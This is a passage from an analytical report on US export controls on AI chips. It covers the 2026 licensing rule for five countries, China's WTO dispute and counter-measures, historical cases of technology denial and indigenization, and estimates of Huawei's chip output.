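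Hendrichs also named buyers connected to the problem only by their location: telecoms companies, research institutes and "sovereign AI" projects, in which a government builds its own national system. He expects new projects to take months longer. Lenders won't release money until a borrower can say when the chips will arrive, and some Malaysian deals had stalled even before BIS published the rule. Even if BIS grants these buyers a licence, it may come too late.

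### What is the evidence of diversion?

BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason for the list, and that concern has a basis. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling chips to China (News, *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access*, 2026), and Hendrichs says that most reported cases of the past two years passed through Southeast Asia.

The evidence varies considerably by country. In an interview with Hindustan Times, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, pointed to Megaspeed for Singapore. For Thailand, he cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers there. That is a case of renting, which the worldwide limit on remote computing also covers, so it is a weaker reason to require a licence for every Thai buyer.

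Fedasiuk also noted that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there. This is poor evidence of diversion. Wong says that most of those chips never enter Singapore, because companies order them there and have them shipped straight to another country. According to Singaporean figures, the share used locally is about 1 per cent. A chip that a Singapore company orders for a data centre in Japan, for example, legitimately counts towards Singapore's total. But ordering through a third country can also hide where a chip ends up, which is presumably why American officials find the figure suspicious.

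The case for restricting Brazil is weak. Fedasiuk called it "the outlier" and admitted that he does not follow the market closely. He guessed that Washington was worried about its size as a computing hub and its loose rules on disclosing who runs a company. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for never explaining why Brazil is on the list. It suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre planned at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, for TikTok, whose founder, ByteDance, is based in China. If that is the reason, BIS could have dealt with the project without requiring a licence for every Brazilian hospital and university, since it already requires licences for Chinese-owned companies anywhere and for large-scale renting to them.

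National laws also differ. Maria Monica Wihardja, of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told CNA that Singapore and Malaysia have export control laws, that Thailand has not fully implemented its own, and that Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade rules. These differences could give BIS a principled reason to treat Indonesia more strictly than Singapore, but BIS put both under the same requirement. BIS may still distinguish between them when it decides on individual applications, since it has promised to consider each country's controls at that stage.

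### The exemption for American companies

HeadTopics describes the effect of the US-headquarters exemption in Singapore as "two-tier", with local operators facing strict licensing and Amazon, Microsoft and Google needing no licences. A Singaporean cloud provider has to compete with these companies. If it waits months for permission to install chips while Microsoft only has to file a report to install the same ones, some of its customers will probably move to Microsoft.

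BIS has legal authority over American parent companies, and it can also point to the monthly reports, in which the seller must state who is receiving the chips, how many, how powerful they are and where they will end up. The rule also makes it harder for Nvidia, the largest American chip company, to sell in the region, so it does not look like simple protectionism.

A Singaporean company could supply the same reports equally well, which weakens the defence. According to National Law Review, the reports contain ordinary commercial facts such as product name, quantity and ultimate owner. A telecoms company in Singapore could have its supplier file the same report and let inspectors count the chips, as Wong has offered. If the company lied, BIS could put it on the Entity List, a severe punishment for a business that depends on American chips. So even on its own reasoning, BIS should offer the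 exemption to any owner who accepts the same checks, perhaps after a trial period.

The exemption is also relevant to the complaint about foreign clouds. Hendrichs said that companies renting from an American provider would notice little change, and that Southeast Asia would mainly lose "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits". This may not matter much to a small company that only wants to use AI, but for a government it means that hospitals, banks and ministries rely on services that a foreign company can cut off, either by its own choice or on a foreign government's orders.

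The Cairo Review compares this dependence with Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk has said that the Ukrainian front would collapse if he turned it off, and the United States reportedly used that dependence as leverage in negotiations. The essay adds that cloud access is easier to control than hardware, because a provider can close an account in minutes but nobody can recall a smuggled chip. It also notes that companies tend to refuse more customers than the law requires.

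US policy created only part of this dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 65 per cent of the world's cloud market, by the essay's count, mostly because they built large and cheap services early. If every chip control were lifted, African researchers would still rent from the same companies. But a rule that gives those companies easier access to chips than their local rivals have makes it harder for any country on the list to reduce its dependence.

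### Pressure to choose a side

Southeast Asian governments have tried to stay neutral between Washington and Beijing and to accept data-centre investment from both. Wihardja told CNA that hosting American and Chinese systems side by side makes these countries look like friends of their friends' enemies. That appearance puts them at a disadvantage under the November rule, because BIS considers cooperation with Washington when it reviews applications.

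A supplier can reasonably ask a buyer not to pass chips on. Export controls depend on promises like this, and a government that refuses to enforce them is choosing to let the chips go to China. The objection is stronger against the limits on renting, because they require a Malaysian company to turn away a Chinese customer even when the chips never leave Malaysia and Malaysian law doesn't prohibit the transaction. China, Malaysia's largest trading partner, may resent Malaysia for complying, while the United States may punish it for failing to comply.

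### No common front

The importing states have not formed a bloc against the controls, partly because some of them have done well by negotiating alone. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. That November the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a much newer model than the H100. The Gulf states could offer money, cheap energy and a strategic partnership. Most importing states cannot make a comparable offer, so private bargaining helps the Gulf far more than it helps countries such as Kenya.

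India has moved closer to the suppliers. The Biden plan had put it in the middle tier, with a national quota like Indonesia's. It is not among the five countries in the November rule, and it has signed the Pax Silica declaration. This is quite a change for a government whose envoy once called the non-proliferation treaty "nuclear apartheid". Fedasiuk thinks India's main difficulty is now its power grid, although he says Washington will want assurance that Indian data centres don't train models for restricted Chinese companies. India has little reason to lead a protest against a system under which it currently fares well.

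Other governments have tightened their own rules. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice to send advanced American AI chips out of the country, but it was still put on the list sixteen months later. Several of the experts who spoke to CNA still thought the November rule could do some good if it pushed Indonesia to pass an export control law and Thailand to implement the one it has.

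Informal protest has worked at least once. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid objections from industry and from American partners and allies. A country could influence the rules without a vote, but only if Washington cared about its objections or Nvidia shared them.

### Do they object to controls, or to these controls?

Very few of these critics want the suppliers to sell chips to everyone. Kumar accepts that the controls may be justified, the Cairo Review does not demand unrestricted access, and Singapore asked for "trusted access" for legitimate companies. They mostly object to how Washington designed the controls, and much of the disagreement would be easy to settle. BIS could extend the exemption to foreign owners who file the same reports. It could publish its evidence on Brazil, or take Brazil off the list. An allowance for small orders,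 which the Biden plan included, would exempt a university that wants a few dozen chips, and the suppliers would lose little security.

Kumar's demand for participation and review would require a larger concession from Washington, which would have to let someone else question its judgment about who is a security risk. But it still concerns how the suppliers run the controls. A review panel could examine whether BIS had applied its stated criteria to Brazil without deciding whether China should get chips.

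The complaint about having to take sides is harder to satisfy. As long as the controls are meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, governments that trade with China will have to help or face consequences for refusing. A say in the decisions might make that burden more acceptable, but it would not remove it.

Dependence on foreign clouds would outlast the controls. If Washington repealed every rule, a ministry in Nairobi would still rent its computing power from an American company, and a later president could restore the rules as quickly as this one repealed them.

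## What legal and diplomatic case does China make against chip controls?

China openly challenges Washington's right to control AI chips, which Singapore and Thailand have avoided doing. It argues that Washington uses the controls to hold other countries back, and that they break trade rules the United States helped to write. China has pressed this case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), under its own trade law and at the United Nations, while restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers need.

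### The complaint at the WTO

On 12 December 2022, two months after BIS issued the first chip controls, China asked the United States for consultations, the first step in the WTO dispute known as DS615. The US trade representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists seven provisions that China says the controls breach. Four are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, and the others are in agreements on investment (TRIMs), intellectual property (TRIPS) and services (GATS). The table gives an assessment of each claim without taking the US security defence into account.

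| Provision | What it requires | China's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| GATT XI:1 | No bans or limits on exports, including through licences; only duties, taxes and charges are allowed | Strong |
| GATT I:1 | The same export rules for every member's buyers | Strong |
| GATT X:1 | Prompt publication of trade rules | Weak |
| GATT X:3 | Uniform, impartial and reasonable administration, with independent review of customs decisions | Uncertain |
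| TRIMs 2 | No investment measures that conflict with certain GATT rules, including XI | Depends on the XI:1 claim |
| TRIPS 28 | Exclusive rights for patent owners, including the right to license | Weak |
| GATS VI | Fair administration of rules on services that a member has opened to foreigners | Uncertain |

China's best claim rests on the WTO's ban on export restrictions. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China on this point, after the United States, the European Union and Japan complained about Chinese export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China dropped the quotas the next year. Requiring a licence that BIS presumes it will refuse also restricts exports, as does the cap that BIS put on sales of H200-class chips to China in January 2026.

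China's equal-treatment claim rests on GATT I:1, which covers formalities on exports as well as imports. A company in Germany can import an H100 without a licence, while a company in China needs one for the same chip, so the United States could hardly deny that it treats the two destinations differently.

The publication claim is weaker because BIS publishes its regulations in the Federal Register. BIS has also restricted chips through letters to individual companies, including Nvidia in August 2022, but the article covers only rules "of general application". To win on administration, China would have to show that officials apply the rules unevenly, because a complaint about a rule's content does not count. China has a better argument about review, because Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from most of the judicial review that other agencies face. The United States would reply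 that the GATT requires independent review only for customs matters.

The patent claim probably fails. Article 28 lets a patent owner stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't exempt the owner from export law when licensing the invention. The services claim depends on which services the United States has agreed to open. It could matter more now that BIS regulates rented computing power, but China filed its complaint four years before that rule and would probably need to file again to challenge it.

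China has also made an objection that is not in the list of provisions. According to Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, its delegates told a WTO meeting in November 2022 that the United States was using the foreign direct product rule to dictate export controls to other members, "trespassing the sovereign rights" of those members. But the WTO agreements contain no general ban on regulating conduct abroad, and the sovereignty at issue belongs mainly to the governments of countries whose factories and data centres Washington regulates. Most of those governments have cooperated or asked for better terms.

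### Who decides what counts as security?

The United States answers the whole complaint with Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception. Paragraph (b) lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The services and intellectual property agreements have almost identical exceptions.

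The United States reads the words "which it considers" as covering the entire paragraph. On that reading, a member settles the matter by invoking security, and a WTO panel (the three or so trade experts who hear a case) can only record that it did so. Since China filed its case, American officials have said that the WTO is the wrong place to discuss national security.

A panel rejected that reading in 2019, in *Russia: Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia invoked the security exception and argued that the panel could not review that decision. The United States, a third party in the case, supported this view. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether a war or an emergency existed. It defined an emergency broadly, as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or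 crisis, or general instability in or around a state, but excluded ordinary political or economic disagreements.

The panel left the rest mostly to the member. A member may define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith, but it must explain them more fully the further the situation is from war. It may also judge which measures are necessary, if they are plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won under this test because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the transit restrictions were related to it.

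A 2020 panel applied the same approach to a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The United States then lost two cases in December 2022. On 9 December a panel ruled against the Trump administration's tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the administration had defended on security grounds. Kanth reports that the panel found the United States had not imposed them in time of war or other emergency. On 21 December another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". It accepted that relations were tense but held that an emergency meant a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations.

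China filed DS615 three days after the steel ruling. The timing may be a coincidence, since the chip controls were only two months old, but the ruling helped China. The United States rejected the ruling and has argued that a state hurt by a security measure can at most seek compensation for lost trade.

If a panel followed earlier rulings, the outcome of DS615 would depend on which part of the exception the United States relied on. An emergency would be hard to prove because the United States and China trade heavily and their presidents meet often, even though they are military rivals with a dangerous disagreement over Taiwan. Two days after BIS announced its latest rule on 16 November 2026, Xi Jinping greeted Donald Trump with a hug at Shenzhen airport. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi that while the two of them were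 in charge, "we'll never have a problem". China's lawyers would presumably cite that remark as evidence that there is no emergency.

The clause on military supply suits the chip controls better. BIS has said since 2022 that the controls are meant to hold back China's military modernisation, and the clause covers goods that reach a military "indirectly". None of the rulings described here was decided on that clause, so a panel would have to decide how indirect the supply may be. The United States could point to Chinese policies that encourage civilian firms to share technology with the army. China could answer that most of the chips would go to shops, banks and universities. It could also argue that the United States would not have reopened sales of the H200 in 2026, with a share reserved for American buyers, if it thought each chip helped to arm an enemy.

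China therefore has a strong claim that the controls break the ordinary rules, but at best an even chance of defeating the military defence. Brazil might do better if it contested its place on the November list. Nobody suggests that Brazil is building weapons to use against the United States, so Washington would have to show that chips sent there are likely to reach the Chinese military, and its public evidence for that is thin.

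### Why the case has not moved

China was entitled to ask for a panel two months after requesting consultations, but it apparently never has. USTR lists DS615 as pending, and the only entries under its proceedings are two US replies, dated 9 February 2023, to requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the consultations. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the United States turned Russia down because of its invasion of Ukraine.

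The most obvious reason for the delay is that a victory would achieve very little. Under WTO rules a losing party can appeal to the Appellate Body, and the ruling is not binding until the appeal ends. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists the American grievances, among them that the body missed its deadlines, treated its past decisions as binding precedent and read new obligations into the agreements. While the body cannot hear cases, the United States can stop any ruling against it from becoming binding by appealing, as it did with both rulings of December 2022. China could not then get the WTO's authorisation to retaliate.

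China may also have reason to avoid a ruling, because a panel that read the security exception narrowly would weaken China's defence of its own controls on minerals if the United States or Japan challenged them.

A similar dispute between two supplier states also ended without a judgment. In 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, also citing security. South Korea requested a WTO panel, according to antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*, which reprints WTO news. South Korea's complaint was much the same as China's against the United States. It took the two American allies four years and a change of government in Seoul to settle the dispute, and South Korea withdrew the case in 2023.

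Defenders of the controls can fairly say that China accepted the security exception when it joined the WTO in 2001, but China accepted it together with a system for deciding disputes about what the exception means. The United States now insists on the exception while preventing that system from working, which weakens the claim that other countries agreed to be subject to American judgments about security.

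### The investigation at home

On 13 September 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into American measures on integrated circuits. It said it suspected the measures of discriminating against China and suppressing its development of advanced computing chips and AI.

The investigation rests on Articles 7, 36 and 37 of China's Foreign Trade Law. Article 7 allows China to take "corresponding measures" against any country that imposes discriminatory trade restrictions on it. Article 36 lets the ministry investigate, and Article 37 lists the methods it can use, such as questionnaires, hearings and inspections.

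The ministry's announcement, which Geopolitechs (2025) published in English, covers four sets of American measures: tariffs on Chinese products since 2018; export controls on chips and chip-making equipment since 2022, along with limits on Americans working for Chinese chip projects; restrictions attached to CHIPS and Science Act subsidies; and May 2025 guidance against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The announcement gave affected parties thirty days to comment and the US government thirty days to request consultations.

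The ministry acted on the eve of trade talks in Spain, hours after Washington added 23 Chinese entities to the Entity List. It also opened an anti-dumping case against American analog chips, which are simpler components used in cars and industrial machines. These moves gave China something to bargain with, whatever the merits of the complaint.

China had investigated discrimination in this way only once before, against Canada. In March 2025 the ministry ruled that Canadian restrictions on Chinese goods were discriminatory, and China imposed 100 per cent tariffs on Canadian canola oil, oilseed meal and peas, and 25 per cent tariffs on seafood and pork. Canada challenged the tariffs at the WTO.

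The ministry does not appear to have issued a ruling on the American chip measures. The normal three-month period ran out in December 2025, although the ministry could extend it. By then Trump and Xi had agreed to a trade truce. According to the law firm Fredrikson, China promised to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including the anti-dumping case. The anti-discrimination case targets the US government's measures rather than a company, so it is unclear whether the promise covered it. The ministry's account of the truce does not mention the anti-discrimination case. That case may be closed, or China may be keeping it for later use.

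Even a ruling would have proved little about discrimination, because the Chinese government was the complainant, the investigator and the judge. The same objection applies to BIS. A ruling would mainly give China grounds in its own law for retaliating. A revision of the Foreign Trade Law has since made retaliation easier. Covington's *China amends foreign trade law to expand countermeasure toolkit* (2026) explains that earlier versions allowed measures against countries, while the new one also authorises the ministry to act against foreign companies and individuals.

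### The charge of "technological hegemony"

China also makes its case to other governments, especially in developing countries. In February 2023 its Foreign Ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which has a chapter on "technological hegemony". The chapter criticizes American sanctions on Huawei and the pressure on allies to exclude the company, but begins its history of chips with Japan. In the 1980s, the United States used trade threats to make Japan restrain its chip exports, although Japan was an ally and posed no military danger. The Foreign Ministry argues that Washington blocks any serious competitor and uses security as the excuse.

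The Japanese case is a precedent for commercial motives, but it doesn't show that security is a pretext in China's case, because the United States never tried to stop Japan from buying advanced chips or equipment.

China sponsored a UN resolution on promoting international cooperation on "peaceful uses" of technology, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2021. The resolution expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes and urges states not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their obligations. Its argument resembles the one developing countries have long made under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but applies to technology in general.

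In the Assembly's disarmament committee, about 75 states supported the draft, about 55 opposed it, including the United States and most of its allies, and more than 40 abstained. The Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution in December 2022, again over Western opposition. China thus won more votes than its opponents but not a majority of the UN's 193 members. The resolutions are not binding, and they leave open who decides which restrictions are "undue", which is the question at issue in DS615.

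China won much wider support in July 2024 for a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted without a vote and the United States co-sponsored. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI but, unlike the earlier texts, does not criticise export controls.

Xi applied the objection to AI on 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing, a day after BIS released its revised chip rules. The initiative, a statement of principles, holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also calls for a larger role for developing countries and for discussion of an international AI body within the United Nations.

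China has since started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. None of the founders named in these reports is a supplier state.

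Four months after Brazil and Indonesia signed, BIS put both on its list of countries that need licences. No public evidence connects the two events, and BIS also listed Singapore and Thailand, which are not among the founders named in the reports. A country can join without endorsing China's case against Washington, since it may want both Chinese training programmes and American chips. Pakistan and Russia have stronger reasons to agree with China, but those reasons have more to do with their relations with the United States than with the merits of the complaint.

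### Strong words after the November rule

China responded to the November 2026 US rule within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

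China then made a concession by extending, on 24 November, its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States for two more months. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), published two days later, reports no countermeasure against the chip rule.

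China does not always show such restraint. In August 2026 it answered American restrictions on Chinese drones, routers and other goods with five measures in a single day. They included tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States, sanctions on seven American companies and the first national security investigation under the Foreign Trade Law, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing by CISTEC, a Japanese export control organisation.

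In November, China had more to lose. The trade truce, which lowers American tariffs, runs only until 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Chinese officials saw the new chip rule as a result of divisions inside the Trump administration and had reason to stay on good terms with the president. She thought reimposing controls on rare earths would end the truce.

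### China's own chokepoints

American officials and companies often reply that China does the same thing. China accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it retaliated against new American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country.

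China's broadest measure came on 9 October 2025. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* (2025) describes it as China's first attempt to apply its export control law to goods made abroad, imitating the American foreign direct product rule. The measure would cover certain foreign products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, or if the maker used Chinese rare-earth technology. For example, a Japanese company selling a magnet to a Dutch machine builder would need a licence from Beijing if Chinese dysprosium made up 0.1 per cent of the magnet's value. The American threshold for foreign goods with American content is generally 25 per cent, but 10 per cent or zero for some goods and destinations.

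China also said it would examine applications case by case when the rare earths were for making the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It was therefore claiming a say over who could make AI chips, on security grounds.

China suspended the October rules a month later as part of the truce, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. Some controls remain in force, including the licences for the seven rare earths and a ban on exporting dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses) to American military users. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese Commerce Ministry institute, defends the controls as a way to protect national security and prevent instability (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)), a justification BIS could give for its own controls in nearly the same words.

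None of this answers China's legal complaint, because a WTO member can't excuse a breach by pointing to someone else's. The United States would have to bring its own case against the mineral controls, as it did over rare earths, winning in 2014. But China can't consistently object on principle to American control over Taiwanese chips while claiming control over Japanese magnets because of their Chinese content.

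The same reasoning limits how far Washington can criticize China's export controls. If American machines in a Taiwanese factory entitle the United States to choose the factory's customers, Chinese metals in a Japanese magnet would seem to entitle China to choose the magnet's buyers. A defender of the American rule would need to show a difference in purpose, such as the military danger of the goods or a genuine effort to limit harm to others.

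The truce weakened both governments' claims to be acting on security alone. China suspended its October rules in return for a one-year suspension of the American rule on companies half owned by firms on the Entity List. Governments can bargain over measures that serve their security, as they do in arms control. But each side had presented its rule as a security necessity and then suspended it within weeks, in a deal that also covered tariffs and port fees.

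China's treatment of foreign chips raises a similar question of consistency. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers and has a commercial interest in the matter, complained to the US government that Chinese authorities impose domestic chip requirements, write discriminatory standards and favour local firms in public purchasing (SIA (2025)). If the complaint is accurate, the United States could bring its own WTO claim, but these practices would not give it a defence against China's claim.

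Military use is the only argument for the controls that counters the legal claim, because the WTO agreements allow an exception on that ground. That argument is a much better reason to refuse H100s to a Chinese company that works for the army than to limit what a Malaysian data centre may rent to a Chinese film studio.

### Would a Chinese order be more equal?

A final reply is that China's alternative would have its own hierarchy. China is one of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and it has a veto on the UN Security Council. It speaks for developing countries on AI but is far ahead of them, and Chinese and American companies together run most of the world's data centres that rent out computing power for AI.

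The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could still give developing countries a say they lack at BIS. Its founding agreement promises "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", according to Xinhua, and its members chose to join, unlike the countries subject to American controls. But China proposed, leads and hosts the organization. The aims Xinhua reports include no duty to share chips or models and no limit on China's own controls. If Beijing refused a Japanese magnet maker a licence, the company would have no independent body to appeal to, just as a Malaysian data centre has none when BIS refuses it chips.

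## Does a regime seen as unfair provoke evasion and home-made substitutes?

Critics of chip controls often add to their moral complaint a practical warning that governments which resent the controls will evade them or build domestic substitutes (indigenization). The warning is trivial if it means only that people who can't buy something look for another way to get it. The stronger claim is that a government which rejects the suppliers' right to make the rules will evade the controls, tolerate evasion by others or build substitutes more than its need for chips, their price and its security fears alone would lead it to do.

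Most writing on the subject doesn't separate the claim that export controls provoke evasion and substitutes from the claim that perceived unfairness does. The Cairo Review says that export controls give China an incentive to develop its own technology. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits and may be counterproductive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes Chinese firms' success in working around shortages as a rational market response. All of this could also be true of a fair embargo.

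### Why people and states comply

The psychologist Tom Tyler gave the idea its best-known support in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, how likely they thought they were to be caught, and whether they felt obliged to obey. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of punishment. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

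If this carries over to states, Brazil's complaint that BIS never explained its listing matters for enforcement as well as for fairness. But Tyler relied on self-reports, and law-abiding people may think better of the police. A 2017 review by Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found little evidence that improving people's opinion of the authorities makes them obey more. Governments also differ from Chicago motorists, since a few officials decide for millions of people and have lawyers to tell them what they can get away with.

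In a 1999 article, the political scientist Ian Hurd applied the idea to states, distinguishing three reasons to follow a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate. All three can produce the same behaviour, so he looked for cases where they would lead to different behaviour, and later studied the United Nations sanctions on Libya.

The Security Council banned flights to Libya in 1992 to make it hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing. Libya offered a trial in a neutral country and spent years telling other governments that the sanctions were unjust. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban that September unless Britain and the United States accepted such a trial. Both countries accepted in August, and the Council suspended the sanctions the next spring after Libya gave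 up the suspects. The African states were not under sanctions themselves, so their decision can't be explained as a reaction to being denied something. Libyan money and friendship might explain it, because Muammar Gaddafi was courting African leaders at the time.

Libya's case suggests two ways to test whether resentment matters. If it does, third countries that lose little from a control should still refuse to help enforce it when they think it unjust. Among countries that lose the same technology, those that think the rule unfair should also work harder to develop a substitute than those that accept it.

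### What India built, and what South Korea gave up

People often cite India's supercomputers as an example of a control that backfired. India wanted a powerful American Cray machine, but the US government licensed only a weaker one. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to build an alternative. The centre finished the PARAM 8000 on time in 1991.

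The refusal clearly mattered, but Indian engineers had already started building parallel computers, and the National Aerospace Laboratories had one working in 1986. India also didn't replace the hardest part, the processors. The PARAM 8000 used processors from the British company Inmos, and later models used American ones. According to the Cairo Review, the United States faced the same decision over Brazil and Israel two years later. Comparing what all three governments did next would be a better test than looking at India alone.

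The rocket engine took much longer. In 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn supercooled liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the technology to make them from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States said the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among suppliers that India had not joined, and in May 1992 it put two-year sanctions on both agencies. Russia gave way in 1993 and sold India engines without the technology. ISRO started developing its own engine in 1994, lost the first one in flight in 2010 and flew one successfully in January 2014.

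Indians had good reason to think this unfair. Cryogenic fuel takes hours to load, so such an engine is a poor choice for a missile, and American and French companies had earlier offered India engines of the same type. But ISRO had studied building its own cryogenic engine in the 1980s, before it decided to buy, and it wanted to launch heavy satellites without depending on anyone.

South Korea, an American ally, joined the missile regime in 2001. Like India, it bought rocket stages from Russia under terms that kept the technology secret, then built its own engines, which first put a satellite in orbit in June 2022. Both countries ended up with a home-made engine, though India had protested loudly and South Korea belonged to the regime. This is what we would expect if denial and national ambition were the main causes.

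South Korea is also the standard case of pressure that worked. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Washington decided to withdraw a division of troops. He arranged to buy a plant from France to extract plutonium from spent fuel. The United States threatened its security ties with Seoul and its financing of South Korean reactors, and Park cancelled the purchase in January 1976, although some related research seems to have continued for a few years.

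Pakistan had ordered the same kind of plant from the same French company. The United States pressed Pakistan as well, and France stopped its help in 1978. Pakistan switched to enriching uranium and tested a bomb in 1998. Both governments faced much the same denial, and the NPT was as unequal for one as for the other. But South Korea risked losing an American security guarantee, while Pakistan had just lost its eastern wing, now Bangladesh, in a war with India, which then tested a nuclear device. Security explains well enough why the two countries responded differently, without any appeal to fairness.

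Resentment did play a part in one case. When Japan tightened its licensing of three chipmaking chemicals in 2019, citing security, many South Koreans thought this was a pretext for punishing them over court rulings on wartime forced labour. Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three, fell by more than 80 per cent in two years as chipmakers found other suppliers. Fear of a shortage could explain that fall, but not the drop of more than 99 per cent in Japanese beer exports to South Korea in September 2019, because Japan had not restricted beer. The boycott shows that an angry public will give up a product that is easy to replace, but AI chips are much harder to replace than beer.

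### China's chips before and after October 2022

China wanted its own chip industry long before BIS restricted AI chips. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and plans accompanying its *Made in China 2025* programme called for it to make 70 per cent of the chips it used by 2025. Huawei released its first Ascend AI processor in 2018. In July 2022 analysts found that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was already making 7-nanometre-class chips, well beyond what most experts had expected.

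The United States began cutting off Chinese companies before October 2022. It barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts for three months in 2018, put Huawei on its Entity List of restricted companies the next year and then barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips. China's leaders therefore had evidence that their supply was at risk, as well as an older ambition to spend less on imports and move into a profitable industry.

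Output has grown quickly since then. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei is still far behind Nvidia.

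| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of one chip on 4-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |

Huawei's output in 2026 will supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, on the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72 per cent in the United States.

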